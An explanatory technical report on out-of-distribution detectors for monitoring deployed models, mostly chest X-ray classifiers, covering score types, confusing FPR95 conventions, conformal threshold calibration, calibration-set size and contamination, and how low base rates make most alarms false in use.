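# Out-of-distribution detection for model monitoring: false-positive targets and the limits of tests on synthetic outliers

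## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how its errors are counted

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies when a deployed machine-learning model receives an input unlike the data its developers built it on. A detector gives each input a numerical OOD score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Some systems send flagged inputs to a person, while others withhold the model's answer.

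Suppose a hospital uses a classifier that reads frontal chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from two makes of machine, and new images from those machines are its in-distribution inputs. Then the hospital buys a machine from a third maker, whose images have a different contrast and grain. The classifier goes on producing an answer for every image, because that is all it can do, and the answers may or may not get worse. *AdverX-Ray* (2025), which presents a detector for this kind of change, cites earlier work in which acquisition settings, device maker and geography cut the F1 score on chest X-rays by up to 6%. (F1 combines how many findings a classifier catches with how many of its calls are right.)

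Medical imaging systems can also receive the wrong kind of image. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* mentions limb X-rays uploaded to a chest system by mistake. In *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025) built a detector for side-on chest X-rays sent to a system meant for frontal ones. Regulators are also interested in this problem. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration co-wrote *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a way to monitor medical imaging devices for data drift.

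The detector flags an input x when its score S(x) is above the threshold λ. Developers usually choose λ by calibration, which means scoring normal inputs kept out of training and picking the value that flags a small share of them, such as 1%.

### Four common scores

Detectors differ mostly in how they compute S. For all four scores below, a higher value means a more unusual input, though several of the original papers use the opposite convention.

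A classifier's last layer produces one number per class. The softmax function raises *e* to each number and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used the largest of these, the **maximum softmax probability**, as a sign of familiarity, so one minus it can serve as the OOD score. An image with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 scores 0.10, and an image with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 scores 0.60. The probabilities are poor guides when taken literally. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. It gave real digits even higher probabilities, so the score still ranked noise as more unusual than a digit about nine times in ten.

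**Mahalanobis distance.** Inside a neural network, each input becomes a long list of numbers called features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the average feature list μ_c for each class c in the training data, plus one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how the features vary together. For an input with features f(x), the score is the smallest value over all classes of

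(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The matrix scales deviations by how much the features normally vary. If the features vary independently, a feature with a standard deviation of 4 adds (8/4)² = 4 to the score when it is 8 away from its average. With a standard deviation of 1, the same deviation adds 64.

**Nearest-neighbour distance.** Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, score a new input by its distance to its k-th closest neighbour in the training set. Their method scales every feature list to length 1 and stores the lists for the training set. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, it doesn't assume that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud, and their statistical test on real features found that the classes didn't have that shape. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With k well above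 1, a single unusual training image can't make a strange input look normal.

**Perplexity.** For text, a language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability:

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})), for a text of T tokens.

If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4; at 1/100 each, it would be 100. Ordinary text from the model's own field scores low. Perplexity can miss repetitive text, because a phrase repeated many times becomes very predictable, however odd it is. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports this weakness, but its perplexity formula is the reciprocal of the one above, so a high value in that paper indicates normal text. Perplexity is also a poor measure of the quality of a model's output on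 unfamiliar text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), the rank correlation between perplexity and human ratings of summaries was a modest 0.256 on familiar articles and fell to 0.068 on one outside dataset.

### New content, new conditions, and harm

An X-ray of a foot and a chest X-ray from a new machine are unfamiliar to a chest X-ray classifier in different ways. The foot X-ray shows new content, so none of the classifier's labels would be right. Researchers call this semantic shift. The new machine changes how the image looks, but the right answer is still one of the classifier's labels. This is usually called covariate shift, or background shift in text.

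Researchers disagree on whether the definition of OOD should include the second kind. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used image benchmark, say it should not, because a blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog and an ideal detector would not flag it. From here on, this report uses "OOD input" or "outlier" more broadly, for any input from a different population than the data used to develop the system. This includes the new machine's images.

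The choice can turn an error into a success without any change to the detector. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) describes a test in which the researchers held out all scans from one scanner manufacturer and then ran the detector on them. One version flagged about 9% of scans from GE machines and 10% from Siemens machines, which the paper counts as false alarms. For a hospital that wanted to be alerted to new scanners, the same figures would mean that the detector misses about nine in ten of the scans it should flag.

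A detector flags unfamiliar inputs, but the model may still get them right. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) found across more than 500 models that the ability to flag inputs outside a system's domain was largely independent of the ability to stay accurate on shifted data.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports experiments in which a harmless change in the text was, if anything, easier to detect than a harmful one. A classifier trained to tell positive from negative movie reviews was tested on Yelp reviews of businesses. Its accuracy was 94.4%, slightly better than its 93.8% on movie reviews, yet perplexity ranked a random Yelp review as more unusual than a random movie review 98.7% of the time. Another classifier, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, fell from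 90.1% to 67.5% accuracy on text from a new source, and perplexity separated that pair 94.6% of the time. Softmax probability did little better than chance on the Yelp reviews (57.5%), which is arguably the right result, since the classifier was still accurate on them. Softmax probability beat perplexity when the new texts belonged to classes missing from training.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in chest X-rays. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, they tested two classifiers under 30 altered image conditions, such as blur, rotation and changed brightness. Their alarms compared batches of 200 images, whereas the detectors above judge inputs one at a time. An alarm based on internal features fired in 97% of cases, and one based on the classifier's outputs fired in 52%. They also altered the features directly, along directions to which the last layer is insensitive,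 so the outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. The feature alarm fired all six times and the output alarm never did. Badea and colleagues warn that outputs can look stable under changes that later cause failures in some groups of patients, so these results don't show that output-based alarms are better.

### The four outcomes and the rates built from them

Once it is settled which inputs count as outliers, every input ends up in one of four boxes. "Positive" means flagged as OOD. Suppose the hospital tests its detector on 1,000 ordinary X-rays and 50 outliers:

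| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 10 (false positives) | 990 (true negatives) | 1,000 |
| Out-of-distribution | 30 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 50 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags (here 10 of 1,000, or 1%). Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of outliers that it flags (30 of 50, or 60%). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers (30 of 40, or 75%). FPR and recall each use one row of the table, but precision uses both, so it also depends on the base rate, the share of all incoming inputs that are OOD (50 of 1,050, or about 5%).

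Accuracy is nearly useless here, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out. The detector in the table is right on 1,020 of 1,050 inputs (97%), but a detector that never flags anything would be right on 1,000 (95%), even though its recall would be zero.

All of these numbers depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more outliers but also flags more normal inputs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against FPR for every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random normal input, with ties counting half. For example, suppose four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three outliers score 4, 7 and 9. The outlier scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs (the exception is 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.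 The percentages for the text experiments above are AUROCs.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. A monitoring team that can tolerate false alarms on 1% of normal inputs works at the far left edge of the ROC curve, where two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of outliers.

### When "false positive" means the opposite

Much of the research literature calls in-distribution data the positive class. A false positive is then an outlier that the detector *accepted*, which is a false negative in the table above. This convention makes some sense if you think of the detector as a gate that admits good inputs, but it makes published figures easy to misread.

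"FPR95" (also written FPR@95 or FPR@TPR95) is the false-positive rate when the true-positive rate is 95%. It is the figure most likely to be misread, because papers differ on which class is positive. *In or Out?* (2023) treats normal inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the fraction of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats outliers as positive, so its FPR95 is the probability that a normal input raises a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) pointed out this mismatch in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* and noted that some papers never state which class they treat as positive.

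| Published figure | Positive class in the paper | Meaning when "positive" is "flagged as OOD" |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | In-distribution | Share of outliers missed at a 5% FPR; recall is 100% minus the figure |
| True-negative rate at 95% true-positive rate | In-distribution | Recall at a 5% FPR, with no conversion |
| FPR95, or false-alarm rate at 95% recall | Outliers | FPR when recall is 95% |

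The figure in the last row can't be converted to recall at a 5% FPR without the ROC curve, because it describes a different point on that curve. AUROC is the one number that doesn't depend on which class is called positive, provided the scores are reversed when the classes are swapped.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated several detectors, two of which had the same AUROC of 84.68%. At a 5% FPR, the first detector caught about 54% of outliers and the second about 20%. The first missed 46.5% of outliers when it accepted 95% of normal inputs, while the second flagged 46.3% of normal inputs when it caught 95% of outliers. Either number could appear in a paper as "FPR95", and a reader who compared the two would conclude that the detectors perform about equally well.

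Papers differ on whether in-distribution data or outliers count as the positive class. The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treated in-distribution data as positive; version 1.5, a year later, switched to outliers. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, also calls outliers positive, yet it describes its FPR@95 as the false-positive rate when 95% of in-distribution data is correctly classified. With outliers as positives, that rate would be 5% for every detector, so the reported figure is presumably the share of outliers missed. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still labels in-distribution data as positive. It's worth checking which class a paper calls positive before using its FPR95.

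*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) cites the OpenOOD benchmark to report that thresholds set for a 95% true-positive rate can lead to false-positive rates of 60% to 96%. The paper labels in-distribution data as positive, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector accepts, such as a brain scan showing an unfamiliar disease that the system diagnoses anyway. The detectors were therefore accepting 60% to 96% of outliers while flagging 5% of normal inputs. If outliers are labeled as positive instead, this is a recall of 4% to 40% at a 5% FPR. A recall of 4% is slightly worse than flagging 5% of all inputs at random, which would catch about 5% of outliers.

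These figures come from a 2022 comparison of methods published up to that year, in which Yang and colleagues ran each method only once on standard image collections. Other tests from the same year gave much higher recall. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues reported average FPR95 values, again with in-distribution data as positive, that convert to a recall of 42% for softmax probability, 62% for Mahalanobis distance and 71% for nearest neighbours. The best version of their own method averaged 89%, but reached only 61% when the outliers came from CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs of other classes. All of these recalls are for a 5% FPR. At a 1% FPR the threshold is higher, so recall can't be higher than at 5%.

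## Setting the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate

A monitoring team can choose a threshold that flags about 1% of normal inputs without ever having seen an outlier. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before training begins, set aside some in-distribution inputs and use them for nothing else. These form the calibration set.
2. Train the model and the detector on the remaining data, then compute the OOD score of every calibration input.
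3. Sort the calibration scores and count down from the top until you reach the target share. With 1,000 scores and a 1% target, the threshold is the tenth-largest score, and the detector flags anything above it.
4. Freeze the threshold, along with the model, the detector and any image processing that comes before them, because a change to any of these changes the scores.
5. Run the frozen detector on a second batch of unused normal inputs and count the flags.

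If the hospital uses 1,000 new X-rays in the last step, it should expect about 10 flags. Both the threshold and the count vary by chance, so a sound procedure gives between 3 and 20 flags about 95% of the time. Forty flags would mean something had gone wrong. If the team then adjusts the threshold until the count comes to 10, those X-rays become calibration data, and the next check needs a new batch.

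Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, ran this kind of check on an image detector. They set thresholds for a range of target false-positive rates on CIFAR-10 images kept out of training, and the rates on separate test images closely matched the targets. Their detector computes two statistics, converts each to a percentile among normal images, and uses the larger as its score. A normal image can score high on either statistic, so if each alone flags 1% of normal images, the two together can flag up to 2%. They therefore used half of the calibration images to compute the percentiles and the other half to set a threshold for the combined score.

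### Why training data gives the wrong threshold

A detector tends to give its training inputs lower scores than new inputs from the same population, because its parameters were fitted to those examples. If a team using Mahalanobis distance estimates the mean and covariance of 100 normally distributed features from 200 images of one class, those images have an average score of 99.5, but new images of that class average about 204. A threshold that flags 1% of the training images would flag about 99% of the new ones. With 10,000 training images, the two averages are about 100 and 101, so the error is much smaller. The nearest-neighbour score has a more extreme form of the same problem, because every training image is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero.

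Freezing the detector before scoring its training data doesn't make those scores suitable for setting the threshold, because the detector has already been fit to that data. Chen, Kur and colleagues make this point about a component of their own detectors in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026). Their detectors use a language model's internal activity to flag unsafe text, and their proposed calibration procedure uses a separate sample of safe text.

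### The conformal p-value

Step 3 has a more formal version, which comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn the ranks of scores into error guarantees. For a new input with score s and a calibration set of n inputs, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means few normal inputs scored as high as this one. The detector flags the input if p ≤ α, where α is the target false-positive rate.

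Suppose n = 1,000 and α = 1%. If nine calibration scores are at or above the new score, p = 10/1,001, or 0.999%, and the detector flags the input. If ten are, p = 11/1,001, or 1.099%, and it doesn't. The detector therefore flags an input exactly when its score is above the tenth-largest calibration score.

To see why this holds the false-positive rate to 1% on average, suppose the new input is normal. The argument needs all 1,001 scores, including the new one, to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. If no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001, so its chance of being in the top ten is 10/1,001, or just under 1%. The argument doesn't depend on the formula for the detector's score or the shape of the score distribution.

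The extra 1s in the formula count the new input alongside the calibration inputs. Without them, a team might use the eleventh-largest score as its threshold, since exactly ten of the 1,000 calibration inputs are above it. A new normal input would exceed that threshold 11 times in 1,001, or about 1.1% of the time instead of 1%. The difference is larger when n is small.

In general, the average false-positive rate is α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number, then divided by n + 1. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (Vejling, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the lower limit on the rate and α as the upper limit. Tied scores make p-values larger, so they can only make false alarms rarer. The guarantee fails if normal inputs change after calibration, because the old and new scores are then no longer exchangeable.

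### How far one calibration set can miss the target

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. If a thousand hospitals each collected 1,000 X-rays from the same population and set their own thresholds, their false-positive rates would average just under 1%, but a hospital with an unlucky sample might have a rate of 1.6% for as long as it kept the threshold. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, argue that such an average may not satisfy someone with only one calibration set. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raise the same objection to earlier OOD methods.

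It is possible to work out exactly how much the rate varies. Replace each calibration score with the share of the normal population that scores higher. If the scores are continuous, these shares behave like random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the detector. The false-positive rate at the tenth-largest score is then the tenth-smallest of 1,000 such numbers, which follows a known distribution called Beta(10, 991). Its average is 10/1,001, and 95% of the time it lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%. For other sizes and targets, Bates and colleagues give the distribution as Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. For a 1% target, it gives these ranges:

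| Calibration inputs | Threshold | Range of the false-positive rate in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Largest score | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 500 | 5th-largest | 0.3% to 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 10th-largest | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 5,000 | 50th-largest | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 100th-largest | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Halving the relative spread of the false-positive rate takes about four times as many calibration inputs. Low targets are also harder to hit, because fewer scores lie near the threshold. Bates and colleagues point out that with 1,600 calibration inputs and a 1% target, a rate above 1.5% is still quite possible (it happens about 3% of the time). With the same number of inputs and a 10% target, a rate above 12% is very unlikely.

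A hospital that wants to be confident that its own false-positive rate is below 1% can use a higher threshold. If it flags only X-rays that score above the fifth-largest of 1,000 calibration scores, its rate will be below 1% for about 97% of calibration sets. The average rate falls to 0.5%, but recall also falls somewhat.

Several papers instead use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which gives a much looser bound. It limits the gap between the share of calibration scores below a value and the share of the whole population below it, for all values at once. In the version that Chen and colleagues prove for a target rate q and m calibration inputs, the true false-positive rate is at most

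q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the added term is √(3.689/2,000), or about 4.3 percentage points. A team with a 1% target could then promise only that its rate is at most 5.3%. The bound is loose because it makes the same allowance everywhere, while estimates of the share above a threshold vary much less in the far tail than near the median. Reducing the allowance to one percentage point would take more than 18,000 calibration inputs. The bound that Bomatter and colleagues derive from the same inequality is looser still, because it also covers the errors in their two percentiles. With the 5,000 images they held out, it adds about 15 percentage points at 95% confidence, even though the rates they measured were close to the targets.

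A bound that covers all thresholds at once is useful if a team wants to move its threshold after looking at the calibration scores. Bates and colleagues recommend one based on the generalized Simes inequality, which is much tighter for high scores than one based on the DKW inequality. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, the Simes bound raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046, while the DKW bound raises it to about 0.04.

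### Repeated patients

These ranges assume that the calibration inputs are independent. Suppose the hospital's 1,000 X-rays come from only 100 patients, with ten almost identical images each. The ten highest scores then belong to one patient, so the threshold is effectively the largest of 100 scores, and the range is 0.03% to 3.6%, as in the first row of the table. Images of the same patient usually differ more than this, so in practice the effective sample size is between 100 and 1,000.

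Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, studied this problem in factory inspection, where a detector must work on a product category it hasn't seen. Each of their tests had between 72 and 191 images for checking a threshold, but the images came from only three or four categories. They could certify a usable threshold in 37% to 60% of cases when they counted images as the independent units, but in none of 960 configurations when they counted categories. The image-based calculation is valid only for new images from the same mix of categories.

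Showing with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 20% takes at least 14 independent categories, even if none of them produces a false alarm. The minimum rises to 29 categories for a 10% rate, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. For example, if the true rate were 5%, the probability of seeing no false alarms in 59 categories would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 0.05.

A hospital whose future inputs will come from new patients should treat each patient as one independent sample. It can keep one image per patient in the calibration set, though this discards data. It should also keep all of a patient's images on the same side of the split between training and calibration. Otherwise, the detector will be trained on near-copies of the images used to set its threshold.

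### Very small calibration sets

With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with a 1% target can never flag anything if n is below 99. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) used a 1% target with at most 50 clean images for calibration, and both the false-positive rate and recall were zero.

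The same problem is milder in less extreme cases. *Watermark in the Classroom* (2025) describes a method for detecting AI use in student essays beyond what the instructor permits. Its false-positive rate approached the 5% target as the number of calibration essays grew. Rounding alone would produce this trend, because it would give an average rate of 3.2% with 30 essays, 3.9% with 50 and 5.0% with 200. Recall on the subtler violations was below 50% with 30 essays and stayed low with larger sets, so having too few calibration essays was only part of the difficulty.

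Dividing a calibration set can also leave few examples in each part. The detector in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) uses a separate calibration set for each class. It worked well on a dataset with about 600 calibration images per class but performed very poorly on two datasets with fewer than 1,400 training images in total. The paper suggests coarse p-values as a plausible cause, because the same network did much better with a score that didn't use them.

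With only four normal images per product, Thai and Nguyen could not set a target below 20%. At a 20% target, the false-positive rate reached 34.1% on one dataset after they artificially corrupted the test images. On a second dataset, the same procedure flagged fewer normal images than the target. The corruption breaks exchangeability, so the small sample alone doesn't explain the 34.1% rate, and a larger calibration set of uncorrupted images wouldn't have restored the guarantee.

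Adding randomness allows p-values below the usual minimum. Suppose a new input scores above all 50 calibration inputs. Its p-value would normally be 1/51, or about 2%. The randomized method draws the p-value uniformly between 0 and 1/51, so at a 1% target the detector flags the input about half the time. The average false-positive rate is then exactly 1%. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, prove that a method of this kind is valid even with tied scores, but they conclude that it generally can't replace a larger calibration sample. Randomization can also lead the detector to flag one of two identical X-rays and not the other, which may be hard to explain to a radiologist.

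### Outliers hidden in the calibration data

Calibration sets often contain a few unnoticed outliers, which usually make a detector flag too few inputs. Suppose five of the hospital's 1,000 calibration X-rays are really foot X-rays, and they have the five highest scores. The tenth-largest score overall is then the fifth-largest among the 995 chest X-rays, and the average false-positive rate falls to 5/996, or about 0.5%. The higher threshold also makes the detector miss more real outliers.

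Hidden outliers with unusually low scores can cause the opposite error, but it tends to be small. With 50 such outliers among 1,000 calibration inputs, the threshold is the tenth-largest of 950 normal scores, and the average false-positive rate rises to only 10/951, or 1.05%.

Bashari and colleagues measured the effect with CIFAR-10 images as normal data, outliers from six other image collections, and the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues. They mixed outliers into both the training and calibration sets and set a target of 1%. The table gives the false-positive rates averaged over the six collections:

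| Treatment of the calibration set | 1% outliers | 3% outliers | 5% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Delete the highest scores | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Inspect the 50 highest scores and delete confirmed outliers | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Deleting the highest calibration scores without inspecting the inputs raises the false-positive rate above the target, because some of those scores belong to normal inputs. If all 1,000 calibration inputs are normal and a team deletes the top ten scores, applying the usual rule for a 1% target to the remaining 990 puts the threshold at the nineteenth-largest of the original scores. The average false-positive rate is then 1.9%.

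Inspecting the 50 highest-scoring images avoided this and recovered most of the lost recall. With 5% outliers, it raised recall by 79% relative to no cleaning, while removing every outlier raised it by 96%. This seems a good use of a small labelling budget, provided the inspectors can recognize an outlier. They would easily spot a foot but might miss a subtle change in scanner settings.

### Thresholds set with stand-in outliers

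A team can also choose its threshold by how well it separates normal inputs from examples that stand in for outliers. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) trained image classifiers to output a confidence value along with each label, and used that value to flag inputs with low confidence. Their stand-ins for outliers were held-out normal images that the classifier got wrong, and they picked the threshold that best separated these from the images it got right.

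They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with outliers from three other photo collections. They averaged two error rates, the share of normal images flagged and the share of outliers missed. Across three networks, this average was between 10.6% and 12.7% when the threshold was chosen on misclassified images, and between 9.1% and 10.9% when it was chosen on real examples of the same outliers. They called misclassified images a "conservative proxy" because the resulting threshold was stricter than the best one in every test, so it flagged more inputs.

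The method isn't designed to meet a chosen false-positive rate, so it is a poor fit for a team with a 1% limit. An average error of 10.8% means the two error rates add up to 21.6%, and the false-positive rate could be anywhere up to that total. Averaging the two rates also gives them equal weight, as if half of all inputs were outliers. Misclassified normal images are still in-distribution, so under the definitions used here, each one the detector flags is a false positive.

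The main assumption is that real outliers get scores like those of difficult normal images. This may hold for photos of unfamiliar objects to which a classifier gives two labels similar probabilities. It fails for outliers that the classifier labels with high confidence, which could easily include images from a new scanner. Good classifiers also misclassify few images that can stand in for outliers. The ones in this test got about 3% to 5% of test images wrong, so 1,000 held-out images would supply only about 30 to 50 stand-ins. Artificial outliers are easier to produce in large numbers, but using them to set a threshold also requires assuming that they resemble real outliers.

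### Why calibration says nothing about recall

A detector can meet its false-positive target and still catch almost no outliers. For example, a detector could ignore the X-ray and output a random number as its score. Its scores for normal inputs would be exchangeable, so calibration would work and the detector would flag 1% of normal X-rays as intended, but it would catch only 1% of outliers such as foot X-rays.

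Magesh and colleagues give a less artificial example. A detector adds two scores, each of which follows a bell curve around zero for normal inputs. Some outliers raise the first score by 1 and lower the second by 1. The sum's distribution is unchanged, so the detector flags these outliers exactly as often as normal inputs. A detector that examined the two scores separately could notice the change, but a team couldn't learn which kind of outlier to expect from any amount of normal calibration data.

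A guarantee about recall therefore needs some assumption about the outliers. Magesh and colleagues state this directly. Bomatter and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they try to analyse missed outliers, because they can derive a formula only by assuming a particular mathematical relationship between the outliers and the normal data. In their tests, the same detector's performance varied greatly with the choice of outliers. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, it had an AUROC of 0.946 on photos of house numbers and 0.671 on photos of celebrities' faces, although its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate would be the same in both cases.

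Recall also varies greatly between detectors held to the same false-positive rate. Chen and colleagues compared seven detectors that used the internal activity of the language model Ministral 8B and were trained only on safe text. At a false-positive rate of 5%, average recall on three kinds of unsafe text ranged from 2.2% to 69.4%.

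## What a fixed false-positive rate means once the detector is in use

Suppose a company runs the chest X-ray classifier for several hundred hospitals and receives 100,000 images a day, 100 of which are outliers. At a 1% false-positive rate, the other 99,900 images produce 999 false alarms, and someone has to look at each one.

### Choosing the target

The simplest starting point is the number of alarms reviewers can handle. If a company's reviewers can check 400 flagged images a day, and up to 100 of those could be real outliers, there is room for 300 false alarms, or 0.3% of 100,000 normal images. A company that doesn't know how many outliers to expect can divide 400 by 100,000 and aim somewhat below 0.4%. Both should also leave a margin for chance variation in the calibration sample, because with 1,000 calibration images a 0.3% target can give a true rate anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.7%.

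The harm a miss would do matters too. Suppose that raising the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 1% would raise recall from 85% to 95%. The company would catch ten more outliers a day and get about 500 more false alarms, or 50 per extra outlier. At two minutes per alarm, staff would spend 100 minutes on false alarms for each extra outlier caught. That is probably worthwhile if the classifier would have given a dangerous answer, but probably not if it would have classified the image correctly anyway. The calculation also depends on the recall estimates. If recall on real outliers rose only from 33% to 37%, there would be 125 more false alarms for each extra outlier caught.

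The two calculations can give different results. If a 1% rate is best on cost but the staff can check only 400 images, the company needs more reviewers or a better detector, because a lower threshold would produce alarms that nobody reads.

### One day of alarms

Suppose the company finds enough reviewers and chooses a 1% target. Its tests on synthetic outliers gave a recall of 95%, but recall on the outliers that actually arrive is 37%. The table compares the day the company expects with the day it gets:

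| | Expected (95% recall) | Actual (37% recall) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 999 | 999 |
| Outliers flagged | 95 | 37 |
| Total alarms | 1,094 | 1,036 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| Outliers missed | 5 | 63 |

Precision is low in both columns because outliers are rare. For a base rate π, recall r and false-positive rate f,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has 99% precision on a test set in which half the inputs are outliers. Its precision falls to 49% when 1% of inputs are outliers, 8.7% when 0.1% are, and 0.9% when 0.01% are. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor estimate of precision in use unless outliers are about as common in both.

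*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same problem in software that detects break-ins to computer systems. In its example, a small site produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even if the software caught all 20, a third of its alarms would be false at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

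Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate matters far more than recall. At one false alarm per 100,000 records, reducing recall from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from 67% to 58%. But when most alarms are false, precision is roughly proportional to recall, so it falls by more than half in the table above.

Low precision can also affect how people respond to alarms. Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring all alarms, even with enough time to check each one. The paper mentions a rule of thumb among security specialists that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the day, when staff are used to false ones. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The company's reviewers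 expected about 11 false alarms for each outlier and are getting 27, so they may start ignoring alarms even when they have time to check them.

### Why the number of alarms doesn't reveal recall

The company gets 1,036 alarms instead of 1,094, about 5% fewer. A false-positive rate of 1.06% instead of 1.00% would add about 60 false alarms and hide that difference completely. Calibration can't set the rate that precisely. With 1,000 calibration images, the rate usually falls between 0.5% and 1.7%, which means about 500 to 1,700 false alarms a day.

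The daily number of false alarms varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 31. Averaging over a month would reduce this to about 6, but it wouldn't correct a wrong assumption about the false-positive rate. Recall was also 37% from the first day, so the company has no drop to notice.

Checking the alarms gives better evidence. Reviewers would confirm 37 outliers a day instead of the expected 95. However, the company doesn't know how many outliers arrived, so the detector could have caught 37% of 100 or 95% of 39.

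Outliers are rare among the unflagged images at either recall, making up 0.005% of them at 95% recall and 0.06% at 37%. Even at 37% recall, a reviewer would have to check about 1,600 unflagged images, on average, to find one missed outlier. Axelsson noted the same effect in intrusion detection. When intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, however poor the detector.

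### When normal traffic changes

Calibration controls the false-positive rate only while new normal inputs resemble the calibration set. Small changes can matter because the threshold lies far out in the tail of the scores. If normal scores follow a bell curve, raising their average by about 0.02 standard deviations increases the false-positive rate from 1.00% to 1.06%. A 20% increase in their spread would raise it from 1% to 2.6%. The same increase in spread would raise a 10% rate to about 14%, so lower rates increase by a larger proportion.

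The rate can also change with the mix of normal inputs. Suppose 1% of the company's calibration images came from children, and the detector flags 30% of children's images and 0.7% of adults'. The overall rate is about 1%. If the company signs up a children's hospital and the share of children rises to 3%, the overall rate rises to 1.6%. Reviewers get nearly 600 more false alarms a day, even though the detector flags each group at the same rate as before.

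*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) measured a larger change in 96 settings covering images, text and documents. Thresholds set on training data for a 10% target flagged 19.4% of normal test inputs on average, compared with 10.0% for thresholds set on separate test data. Balachandran attributes the gap to a change in the spread of the features between the training and test data. Correcting the average alone didn't help, but correcting both the average and the spread with the true values closed about 75% of the gap. Part of the gap may be the usual effect of setting a threshold on training data.

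The usual remedy is to recalibrate. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which presents a detector for images altered to fool a classifier, calls for fresh normal data from the new setting whenever the classifier, the image processing or the population changes. Someone has to confirm that these data are normal, and teams may be tempted to avoid that work by resetting the threshold on unchecked live traffic.

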